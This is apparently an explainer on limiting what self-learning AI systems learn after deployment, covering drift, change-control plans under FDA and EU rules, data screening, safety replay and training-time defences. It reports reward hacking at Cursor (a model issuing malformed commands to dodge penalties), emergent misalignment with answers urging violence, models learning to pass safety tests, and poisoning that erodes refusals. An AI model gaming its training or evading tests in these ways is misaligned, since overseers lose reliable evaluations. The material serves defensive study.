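# Controlling what a self-learning AI system learns

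## How a deployed AI system keeps learning, and where its learning can be limited

Most AI systems do not learn from the people who use them. A developer trains a model, tests it and releases it, and every user gets the same fixed model until the developer releases another. But some operators keep training their systems after release, often on users' conversations and corrections, so the version in use comes to differ from the version that passed the tests. Controlling what a self-learning system learns means keeping the speed and direction of that change within limits that somebody can check.

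Two overlapping terms describe this kind of learning. Online learning is learning from data as it arrives, in single examples or small batches, while the system is in use, as when a spam filter adjusts each time a user marks a message. Continual learning is learning new things over a long period without retraining from scratch, as when a developer extends a model every few months, starting each time from the previous version.

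### One step of learning

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. The arithmetic is the same for one number as for billions, so an example with one number is enough to explain it.

Take a model with a single parameter, w, that multiplies its input by w. One training example pairs the input 2 with the desired output 6. If w starts at 1, the model outputs 2. The error is the squared gap between output and target, (2w − 6)², which comes to 16. The gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the error rises fastest. With only one parameter it is the ordinary derivative, 8w − 24, which equals −16 at w = 1. The minus sign means that the error rises as w falls. A learning step goes against the gradient, and so raises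 w:

new w = old w − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how large a step the model takes for a given gradient. At a rate of 0.05, w moves to 1.8 and the error drops to 5.76. At 0.125, w reaches 3 and the error drops to 0. At 0.3, w overshoots to 5.8 and the error rises to 31.36, nearly double the starting value, and each further step at that rate increases the error again.

A low learning rate keeps the steps small and stable, but it doesn't change the value they move w towards. Enough steps at 0.05 also bring w to 3, and they would do so even if 6 were the wrong answer. An update is one change to a model's parameters made by learning from data, and a nightly update consists of many small steps like these. Many updates can add up to drift, a gradual change in behaviour, intended or not.

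Developers use the same kind of step in several ways. In fine-tuning, they train an already capable model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, usually questions with desired answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers without a desired answer to copy, a person or a program scores them, and the steps make high-scoring answers more probable. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits which parameters change by training a small added set and leaving the original ones fixed.

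Engineers often use the KL divergence to measure how much a model's behaviour, as opposed to its parameters, has changed. It measures how far one probability distribution over outputs is from another, and is zero when they are equal. If a model used to refuse a certain request 99 times in 100 and now refuses it 90 times in 100, the divergence of the new behaviour from the old is about 0.14 (with natural logarithms).

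### Frozen models and live ones

In the usual cycle, all these steps happen before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, describes the weights of leading models as frozen once a company deploys them, so praising an answer in a chat doesn't change them. Assistants that seem to remember a user are looking up text saved in a separate database. This is also learning in a loose sense, but a person can read and delete the saved text. A change in the weights is spread over a great many numbers, and nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading them.

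The freeze also makes pre-release testing meaningful. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a February 2026 talk, Chan points out that safety evaluations test a static model, and that nobody can assume the results still hold once the model is changing. She adds that current evaluation methods cost too much to run continually.

Few deployed systems update their weights from live use, as far as public reporting shows. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes language models as "deployed as mostly static artifacts", and its tests found common failures both in systems that retrain and in systems that look things up. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a commentary in circulation by June 2026, says one reason the large laboratories have not hurried to change this is that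 they are betting on heavy training before release and on ever longer inputs. If a model can hold six months of work experience in its input, it may not need new weights.

The clearest exception is in programming tools. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours; Daily Dose of Data Science dates that account to March 2026. Outside programming, the best-documented case is Trajectory, a start-up that retrains open models for business customers such as Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants. According to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026), Trajectory's system analyses conversations that Decagon's assistant had to hand over to a human and uses them to reduce similar failures.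 MediaPost reported weekly updates, with hourly updates as a goal. By November 2026, the legal-AI company Harvey and the finance company Rogo were using the service and Trajectory was opening its platform to the public, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. Much of this information comes from Trajectory itself through the press, so it is better evidence that such products exist than that they work well.

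Models that alter their own weights without training are found only in research for now. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight sessions reported under the same protocol, the model withdrew its edit. The researchers ask for a person to approve every model made this way.

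### The learning loop

An invented example illustrates the stages. A software company runs a support assistant, a language model that answers 20,000 conversations a day, and updates it every night from user ratings. The assistant must not disclose account data to unverified callers, and about 20 conversations a day (1 in 1,000) are attempts to obtain such data. The setting is realistic. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts customer-facing work among the earliest markets for continual learning, because support desks produce many similar conversations with visible hand-overs and human corrections.

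Before the assistant's first night of learning, the company needs a written rule about what may change. The assistant's tone, product knowledge and order of questions may change, but its behaviour towards unverified callers must stay the same. Without this rule, nobody can tell afterwards whether a change was an improvement or a fault. The company also needs a tested, approved version of the model that it can compare with later versions and restore if necessary.

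The assistant then receives new data during the day. Its own answers shape this data, because customers rate and reply to them. At this stage, the limit is on the assistant's output. A separate check can block any reply that contains account data when the caller has not passed verification, and this check keeps working however the assistant's parameters have changed.

At night the company selects conversations for training. Screening removes fraudulent or misleading examples. Replay mixes older or safety-related examples into the new data to preserve earlier behaviour. Here, the company could add several hundred past refusals to data from a day with only 20 chances to refuse. The company also sets the order of the training examples, called a curriculum. It also matters which version of the model produced the data. On-policy data comes from the version being trained, so a backlog of last month's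 conversations does not qualify, because the assistant has since changed.

The company must then turn the selected conversations into a training signal, a score for each answer that the training steps are meant to raise. If the score is the rating alone, the model learns to do whatever gets good ratings. The company can instead subtract a penalty that grows with the model's KL divergence from the approved version, so that departing from tested behaviour raises the score only if the rating improves by more than the penalty increases.

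The numerical limits apply at the next stage, when training updates the parameters. A cap on the learning rate keeps each step small, and early stopping ends the night's training before the model has fit all of the data. LoRA confines the change to an added set of parameters. If an update goes too far, projection replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies a stated limit. In the one-parameter model, suppose the approved value is 1 and the rule allows the parameter to be at most 0.5 away from it. The step to 1.8 breaks the rule, so projection replaces it with a step to 1.5.

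Training produces a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in training. The company tests it, compares it with the approved version, and then releases or rejects it. If a fault shows up later, the company can go back to a checkpoint from before the fault.

### What goes wrong without limits

Even the one-parameter model can forget. Suppose it has learned w = 3 from its first example and is then trained on new data that pairs the input 1 with the output 1. Further steps lower w to 1, and the error on the first example returns to 16, even though each step reduced the error on the new data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when new learning overwrites earlier abilities or safeguards.

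Sources disagree about how much of a problem forgetting still is for large models. Transformer treats it as no less inevitable than it was in the small networks of 35 years ago, and mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Chan considers it less of an issue now, because large models have more room for new material and developers have LoRA and replay. These positions are closer than they look, because LoRA and replay only help if developers use them, and the support company that trains on raw ratings uses neither.

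Refusals seem especially easy to lose. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, summarise earlier studies in which fine-tuning made models less likely to decline harmful requests. Small amounts of data, some of it harmless, were enough to cause this, and using LoRA did not prevent it. A night of ordinary conversations about invoices could therefore weaken the support assistant's refusals, even if none of the callers were attackers.

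Attackers make the problem worse through their ratings. A caller who tries to get somebody else's account data and fails will probably rate the conversation badly. Suppose the system refuses all 20 such attempts in a day and gets 20 bad ratings, while a new version discloses the data and gets 20 good ones. The share of good ratings rises by 0.1 percentage points, so the company's main measure improves very slightly even though its most important safeguard has failed completely. Jackson and colleagues report a milder case at Cursor, where a model exploited the way its training examples were filtered. Engineers were discarding examples that contained malformed commands, so the model learned to issue malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoided the penalty for failing.

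Unlike the failures described so far, which stay close to the training data, emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant answering with code that had security vulnerabilities. *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the Japanese summary from the publisher's Nature Asia site, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it was trained to, while the original model rarely did. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some of these answers recommended violence or the enslavement of humanity by AI.

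Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect did not arise in the controls, which were trained on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. The code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered, though researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

Later work found that the effect is far from universal. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to induce it and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training domain. They expressed each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If the rate of a behaviour goes from r to r′, the shift is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), so a rise from 10% to 28% is a shift of 0.2. The average shift across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both of these results are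 somewhat uncertain. LoRA fine-tuning was applied to only part of the Qwen model's unusual architecture, which may explain why so little changed. The Ministral model lost nearly seven percentage points of general capability, so some of its bad answers may be due to incompetence. The team also trained each model on each dataset only once.

Their result for insecure code suggests that a short test can miss harmful changes in a model. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies have used since the original experiment, but showed a shift of 0.18 in discriminatory answers on the longer test.

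A little good data may not undo the damage done by bad data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice produced emergent misalignment, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove it, and a second round of risky advice hardly brought it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice caused misalignment again. The study covers one model and mostly one subject, but it gives a company little reason to rely on the next night's data to repair a faulty update. Reloading the approved version is safer, provided that the company has kept a copy.

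## Writing down which changes are allowed

A company can return to an approved version only if it has already approved one and recorded what the approval covered. It can do both in a change plan, which it writes before the learning starts. The plan lists what the learning may and may not change, identifies the approved version, and names the measurements the company will take after each update. It also states which results trigger a new review and who may stop the learning.

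Wilf-Townsend's *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) asks whether regulators will be able to permit some kinds of learned change and not others, and says this may depend on how the technology develops. US medical regulators already try to do this for much narrower systems.

### Change plans for medical devices

The manufacturer of a medical device generally needs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains its software every few months would have to apply every few months. A law of December 2022 lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that the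 plans are optional.

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in final form in August 2025. It recommends the same three parts as the 2024 edition.

The manufacturer starts with a description of modifications, a short list of specific changes that it can test. The description also covers how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, whether a person or software will install the updates, and whether all devices will change in the same way or each hospital's will adapt separately.

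The next part is a modification protocol, which covers data collection, retraining, testing and delivery. The FDA recommends that manufacturers link every listed change to a specific test, set the passing score in advance and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. If a retrained model misses the score, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. The last part is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

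One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows how such a plan works. Intensive-care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan allows the change if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's sensitivity.

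Measuring the margin from the original device keeps small losses from adding up past the limit. Suppose that sensitivity starts at 95%, the margin is two percentage points, and every retraining lowers sensitivity by one point. If the manufacturer compares each version only with its predecessor, every version passes, and after ten retrainings sensitivity is down to 85%. If it compares each version with the original, the third retrained version fails. The FDA recommends making both comparisons.

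A change can also fall outside the plan by being better than expected. In a variation on the same example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer never specified how it would test predictions, so it has to apply again before marketing the software for that purpose. In another example, a maker of ventilator software has to apply again because it makes a listed change but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, likewise describe the August 2025 edition as requiring manufacturers to follow the plan exactly or make a new submission.

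Real examples are harder to assess from public reporting. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) announced in August that a cancer-planning product could evolve without its developer starting the approval process again. "Self-updating" may overstate what the product does. The description would fit software that learns in the hospital, but it would fit equally well software that the manufacturer retrains in-house and ships in new versions under an authorised plan.

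In the 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans under which software installs updates without a person approving each one. It advises manufacturers to limit the range of these updates and to discuss them with the agency first. According to Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, the August 2025 edition still covers such devices. Under these plans, people must still choose the permitted changes, the tests and the passing scores beforehand.

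Testing probably limits the pace of changes more than the rules do. To test a diagnostic model, a manufacturer needs new patients whose condition clinicians have confirmed, and it will seldom get enough of them overnight. The vendor IntuitionLabs, relying on expert opinion, reports in its guide that most AI devices remain locked and only a small fraction use change plans.

This scheme suits language models less well than it suits alarm software. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper is not guidance and that it starts from the premise that these devices behave differently from traditional software and other AI devices. For example, they accept open-ended inputs and may respond differently to similar ones. Testing every possible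 input is impractical, so the FDA is exploring an approach closer to the way clinicians qualify, with a broad test of competence followed by confirmation in realistic conditions. The FDA also observes that these devices change through their prompts and guardrails as well as through the underlying model, so a change plan that covers only a language model's parameters misses some of the ways its behaviour can change.

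### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has a shorter rule on the same subject for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. The provider of such a system must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a substantial modification. Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Learned changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

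The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains the exception. A system counts as new, and needs its own assessment, if it gets a new intended purpose or a new software architecture that may affect compliance. Automatic changes to how the system carries out its functions do not make it new, provided that the provider has determined and assessed them beforehand.

The Act is much less clear than the FDA's guidance about how precise the provider must be. "The assistant will learn from its users" describes a change in advance, but it would permit almost anything. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, Article 43(2) also lets the provider carry out the assessment without an outside body, so a vague description might go unquestioned until something went wrong.

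Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and mitigate any loops that remain. The support assistant could develop such a loop if it gave curt answers to customers who write in poor English. Those customers would give up early and leave few useful conversations for training, so they would get even worse answers the following month.

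The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* marks these proposed changes in the Act's text. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

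Even then, the rules would probably not cover the support assistant, because answering questions about software is not on the high-risk list. The nightly training is also unlikely to make the company the provider of a general-purpose model, with the legal duties that brings. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, the Commission set the computing thresholds for that relatively high and expects few companies that modify models to cross them. But computing power is a poor guide to the danger here. Small amounts of fine-tuning data can be enough to weaken a model's refusals, so the company needs a change plan whether or not a regulator asks for one.

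### Proposals for general-purpose systems

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) opens with a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies people, so it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.

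The post lists four possible responses and says that none is fully developed. Drift bounds would set a measurable limit on how far a deployed model could move from the version evaluators tested, and exceeding that limit would trigger a new evaluation. Operators would also keep detailed logs of what the model learned from. These would help investigators after a failure, but they would still have to work out which of the logged conversations caused it.

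Another proposal is to separate the stable components that carry the safety behaviour from the components that learn. According to the post, this is difficult because in current models the same weights hold both the safety training and everything else. An operator can more easily put a safeguard outside the model, as the support company does with its check on outgoing replies.

The last proposal, continuous certification, would replace a single approval with permanent monitoring, so that regulators could see the model's behaviour in real time. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also suggest monitoring after release, because a safe model could become unsafe if someone deliberately poisoned its data or if it accidentally unlearned its safety training. They add that much will depend on how developers implement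 continual learning. For example, if every user had a separate learning copy, there would be at least as many models as users, as Wilf-Townsend points out, and monitoring them all could intrude on people's privacy.

The Oxford post raises a further problem with continuous testing. A model that learns from all its conversations also learns from the tests, and may become good at passing them without becoming safer. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data, much as the FDA recommends for devices.

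### Distance or behaviour

A basic objection to drift bounds is that nobody knows which distance predicts harm. Suppose the support assistant used to choose equally between two greetings and now uses one of them 90% of the time. The KL divergence from its old behaviour is about 0.37 in every conversation. Now suppose instead that it used to refuse 99% of attempts to obtain account data and now refuses only half. The divergence is about 1.6 in conversations with such an attempt, but these are only 1 in 1,000, so the average over all conversations is 0.0016. By this measure, a harmless change of greeting is more than 200 times as large as the assistant's most important safeguard failing half the time.

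The company can avoid the problem by setting limits on behaviour instead. It can test how often the assistant discloses account data and decide what rate it will tolerate, without knowing how the distance the parameters move relates to harm. In the FDA's intensive-care example, the manufacturer similarly promises a level of sensitivity, with no limit on how far the parameters may move.

Behavioural limits work well for harms that the company has thought of. They work less well for other harms, because each limit needs a test and somebody has to think of the test. For instance, the usual eight questions missed the discriminatory answers that Domingues and colleagues found with a longer test. Distance is therefore still useful as a warning. An unusually large movement doesn't show that the model has become harmful, but it is a good reason for someone to look. The company should use behavioural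 limits to decide whether an update goes out.

### A change plan for the support assistant

The following plan is for the invented support company, and its numbers are illustrative. The company turns off the check on outgoing replies when it runs the disclosure test, so that the check can't hide a change in the model.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Approved version | Version 1, which passed its tests on 1 March. The company keeps its parameters, its test results and the software needed to run it. |
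| May change | Tone, product knowledge and the order of questions. |
| Must not change | The assistant verifies callers before discussing an account and gives no account data to unverified callers. The learning process has no access to the prompts, the check on replies or the assistant's access rights. |
| Nightly tests | 2,000 attempts to obtain account data and 1,000 ordinary product questions. Version 1 disclosed data in 4 of the attempts and answered 900 of the questions correctly. |
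| Blocks an update | More than 10 disclosures, or fewer than 880 correct answers. |
| Release | Updates that pass go live automatically for six nights. Before the seventh, a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen conversations and decides whether the learning continues. |
| Triggers a new review | Any confirmed disclosure to an unverified caller; three blocked updates in seven nights; an average KL divergence from version 1 above the highest value in a four-week trial; any new task or access right; 90 days since the last approval. |
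| May stop the learning | The engineer on duty or the head of security, either of whom can also restore version 1 without asking anyone. Restarting requires the head of security and the head of support together. |
| Log | The conversations used, the training settings, the test results and the decision for each night, which the company keeps for two years. |

At the limit of 10 disclosures in 2,000, a model facing 20 real attempts a day would write a reply that discloses data about once every ten days, and the check on replies would have to catch it. Version 1 would do so about once every 25 days. The limit also allows for chance, so a model no worse than version 1 would exceed it roughly once a year.

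Suppose one night's training raises correct answers to 915 but also raises disclosures to 14. The plan blocks the update, however good the ratings are. The previous night's version stays in service, and the next night's training starts from that version too, because starting from the rejected checkpoint would carry the fault forward.

The company also has to avoid overusing its tests. If it selects updates with the same 2,000 attempts for a year, it will gradually favour versions that happen to do well on those attempts. It therefore replaces 500 of them each month and runs version 1 on the new ones as well, to keep the comparison fair.

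The weekly reading is meant to catch changes that no test covers, such as a new habit of promising refunds. If the habit appears in 1% of conversations, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. The same sample would usually contain no attempt to obtain account data, so the reviewer's approval is almost no evidence that the system still protects that data.

One person can stop the learning, but restarting it takes two people, one of whom has no stake in customer ratings. This rule guards against pressure inside the company. The head of support probably has targets for those ratings, and a pause in learning may lower them.

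## Screening and mixing the data the system learns from

Even when a change plan states what an assistant may learn, the training data largely determines what it learns. The support assistant learns from conversations with strangers, some of whom want it to misbehave. Each night the company must decide which conversations to train on and what older material to mix in. It can also change what the model learns from a given conversation.

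The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day Tay was posting racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline. On 25 March Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote that a coordinated group of users had exploited a vulnerability, but he did not say what it was.

Microsoft has published very little about how its chatbot Tay learned, although people often cite Tay as a model corrupted by its training data. Some of Tay's worst posts repeated sentences at users' request, which requires no learning. Outsiders still do not know whether the other posts came from changed parameters, stored scraps of users' text or something else. Screening the training data would not have prevented the repetitions, which only a check on Tay's output could have stopped.

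### Admitting conversations

The support company puts every conversation through the same steps before training. The numbers here are illustrative, like those in its change plan.

Screening starts by recording the customer account behind each conversation, the version of the assistant that answered, whether the caller passed verification, the rating, and any correction by staff. If an account later turns out to be fraudulent, the company can find every update trained on its conversations.

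The company then holds the conversation for two days before training on it. Fraud reports and complaints often arrive late, and a burst of strange ratings is easier to recognise once it is over. The delay also makes it harder for attackers to see which of their attempts worked. However, the delay means the data is no longer strictly on-policy, so the company keeps it short even though a longer one would catch more fraud.

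Next, the company removes duplicates, keeping one copy of texts that are identical or nearly identical. Fifty copies of one conversation would change the parameters about as much as 50 different examples that teach the same thing. The company makes an exception for real events. If an outage leads 3,000 customers to ask the same question, it keeps a few dozen of those conversations so that the assistant learns about the outage.

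No account may contribute more than three conversations in any seven days. If the company trains on 4,500 new conversations a night, an attacker who wants to supply 1% of them needs 45 conversations, and so at least 15 accounts. The cheaper accounts are to open, the less protection this limit gives. Where anyone can open one for free, the company should apply the limit to each paying organisation instead.

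Filters then remove abusive or harmful content, broken transcripts and any account data. They also discard ratings from callers who asked for account data and failed verification. Otherwise, attackers' ratings would influence whether the assistant learns to refuse them. The company also has to check that its filters don't create a new incentive, as happened at Cursor, where discarding malformed commands taught the model to produce them.

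Finally, a person reads 100 of the admitted conversations. Fifty are chosen at random, which gives only about a 40% chance of including any of the attacker's 45. The other 50 are therefore ones that look unusual, such as those from new accounts or with very short answers.

### Why filtering for harmful content is not enough

A filter can't catch training examples that weaken a model's refusals but look harmless. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed entries with harmful keywords from Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of ordinary questions and answers. From each they picked 100 outliers, examples that would have an unusually large effect on the parameters of the model they were training, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned the model on only those 100 examples and then gave it 330 harmful requests.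 GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

The average score was 1.18 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the Dolly outliers raised it to 3.71, and fine-tuning on the Alpaca outliers raised it to 3.47. A hundred random examples left it at about 1.2. Openly harmful examples raised it to 3.55, so the harmless outliers did about as much damage.

Few operators would train on 100 examples alone, but the outliers still made the model significantly more harmful when mixed at a 1% share with 2,000 ordinary examples. Much of the damage also remained after a later round of training on 2,000 ordinary examples. Two widely used moderation tools flagged far less in the outliers than in openly harmful data. Many of the first outliers the team found had answers only a few characters or words long, which a company could easily screen out, but a later selection with longer answers did more damage.

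*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way that harmless training data can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. Models sometimes refuse a harmless request because its wording resembles a dangerous one. If the training data pairs that request with a helpful answer, the model learns to answer where it used to refuse, and may then also answer requests that really are harmful.

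To test this, the team reworded each of 100 ordinary requests in four ways, with each version more likely than the last to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse. They kept the training answers the same. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of versions and scored its replies to 520 harmful requests, again from 1 to 5.

| Training requests | Refused before fine-tuning | Harmfulness after fine-tuning |
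|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 6% | 1.07 |
| Level 2 | 18% | 1.62 |
| Level 3 | 49% | 1.72 |
| Level 4 | 88% | 2.03 |

The original model scored 1.01, and fine-tuning on the original wording gave 1.00. The team trained only once at each level, so the small gap between levels 2 and 3 may be chance. The general effect is better supported, because it appeared in all three models the team tested with a larger set of 1,000 reworded requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 2.82 on the same harmful requests. Openly harmful training data did much more damage, with a score of 4.64.

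Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful content, flagged none of the 1,000 examples. Ordinary use would not have revealed the problem either, because the model refused 3.0% of ordinary requests before fine-tuning and 3.5% after.

The support company could produce this kind of data without any attacker. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses verified customers who ask for their own invoices, and staff correct those conversations. Each correction is right, but together they may teach the assistant to comply with every request it used to refuse. The company can check for this by running version 1 on the training requests and counting how often it refuses a request that the training answer fulfills. If the count is high, the company can add similar requests from unverified callers, paired with refusals, so that the assistant learns to treat verified and unverified callers differently.

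### Replaying safety examples

Adding those refusals is a form of replay, and even a few can help. In Guan and colleagues' tests, five safety examples reduced the harm from the outliers. *GR-SAP* (2026) compared different shares of safety examples in training data made up mostly of maths problems. At a 10% share, the OLMo2 model's harmfulness score fell from 2.94% to 1.67% on one set of problems and from 3.02% to 1.38% on another. But larger shares often made models more harmful. As the share approached 30%, Llama3's score rose from 0.86% to 8.07% on the first set.

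Poor examples may be part of the explanation. *DataRx* (2026) found that models became less safe when trained on more examples from a dataset called BeaverTails, while a small number from another dataset, Aegis, made them considerably safer. Guan and colleagues also saw harmfulness rise slightly with more BeaverTails examples. They suspect this is because many of the examples are neutral answers that don't show the model how to refuse.

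The examples also have to cover the right subject. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studied a failure close to the one the support company fears. Four models learned from acceptable answers in a research setting and then behaved badly in a privacy-sensitive one. Adding between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably prevent this, even when they outnumbered the other training data four to one. The support company therefore can't rely on a general safety dataset to protect account data and needs examples of people trying to get that data.

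Replaying safety examples can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in succession, mixing the same 500 safety examples with 5,000 task examples each time. The safety examples consisted of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests, worded to look suspicious, with helpful answers. Mistral's rate of complying with harmful requests fell by an average of 51.1 percentage points from its level before fine-tuning, but its rate of refusing difficult harmless requests rose by 53.4 points.

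The same study tested distillation, in which the model learns to match the original model's probabilities on the replayed examples rather than copy a supplied answer. Compliance with harmful requests fell by 5.4 points and wrongful refusals rose by 5.1. Distillation therefore kept Mistral close to its original behaviour, including its faults, which suits a company whose approved version already behaves well. Combining both methods hardly changed task scores, so a company that tests only the quality of its product's answers could easily miss a rise in wrongful refusals.

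The wording of the refusals also matters. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with the same four words. They also found that a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, which suggests that it was learning to repeat a phrase and learning very little about why the request was harmful.

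The team then trained three models to refuse, using either fixed phrases or replies that explained what was wrong with the particular request, and afterwards trained them on 10,000 ordinary examples. During the ordinary training, the share of harmful replies from Llama-3-8B rose from 42% to 80% with fixed phrases and from 35% to 61% with specific replies. The advantage of specific replies was less clear for Qwen2.5-7B. Its share of harmful replies rose slightly more with them, but still ended lower because it had started much lower. Even with specific replies, all three models ended up responding harmfully to more than half of the requests, so a system that uses them still needs to replay safety examples every night.

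### Changing what the same data teaches

Some conversations contain both something worth learning and something harmful. Suppose the support assistant explains the product well in many of its best-rated conversations but promises refunds too readily in them. Deleting those conversations would also delete the good explanations.

One alternative is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training and removes the instruction when the system is in use. Here the instruction might be "Promise refunds freely." Because the instruction already accounts for the promises, training is less likely to make them the assistant's normal behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) apply this method to code that works only on the supplied tests, changing the training prompts to ask for such code. They found that an instruction protects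 better if it strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. The support company could therefore try several instructions on version 1 and train with the one that produces the most refund promises.

Preventive steering applies a similar idea inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Engineers have the model answer the same questions twice, once under an instruction to show the trait and once under an instruction not to. They average the activations in each case and subtract one average from the other. The difference, e, is a direction that represents the trait. During training they add it to the activations h at one layer:

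new h = h + α × e

α sets how strongly the direction is added. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it, and may even move them away from it to compensate. The engineers stop adding the direction after training.

Both methods are fast enough for nightly use, at least on small models. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,681 examples took about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip. The run trained only a LoRA adapter and kept the steering direction fixed.

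### How the defences compare

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared these methods with replay and with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from departing from its original outputs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four sets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, bad legal advice, bad medical advice and bad security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples.

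The team asked eight unrelated questions, in three formats each, to find out whether the bad behaviour had spread. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold was there to keep nonsensical answers from being counted as misaligned.

They also measured how well the models still learned harmless tasks. One was arithmetic in which the plus and multiplication signs had swapped meanings. Another was answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. In the third, a model with 3 billion parameters learned school maths by reinforcement learning.

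The team tested two main kinds of replay, each adding 5% to the training data. Random replay drew harmless examples from a public dataset. Selected replay used the examples that best separated a good model from a bad one, according to this score:

score = (bad models' loss − good model's loss) / good model's loss

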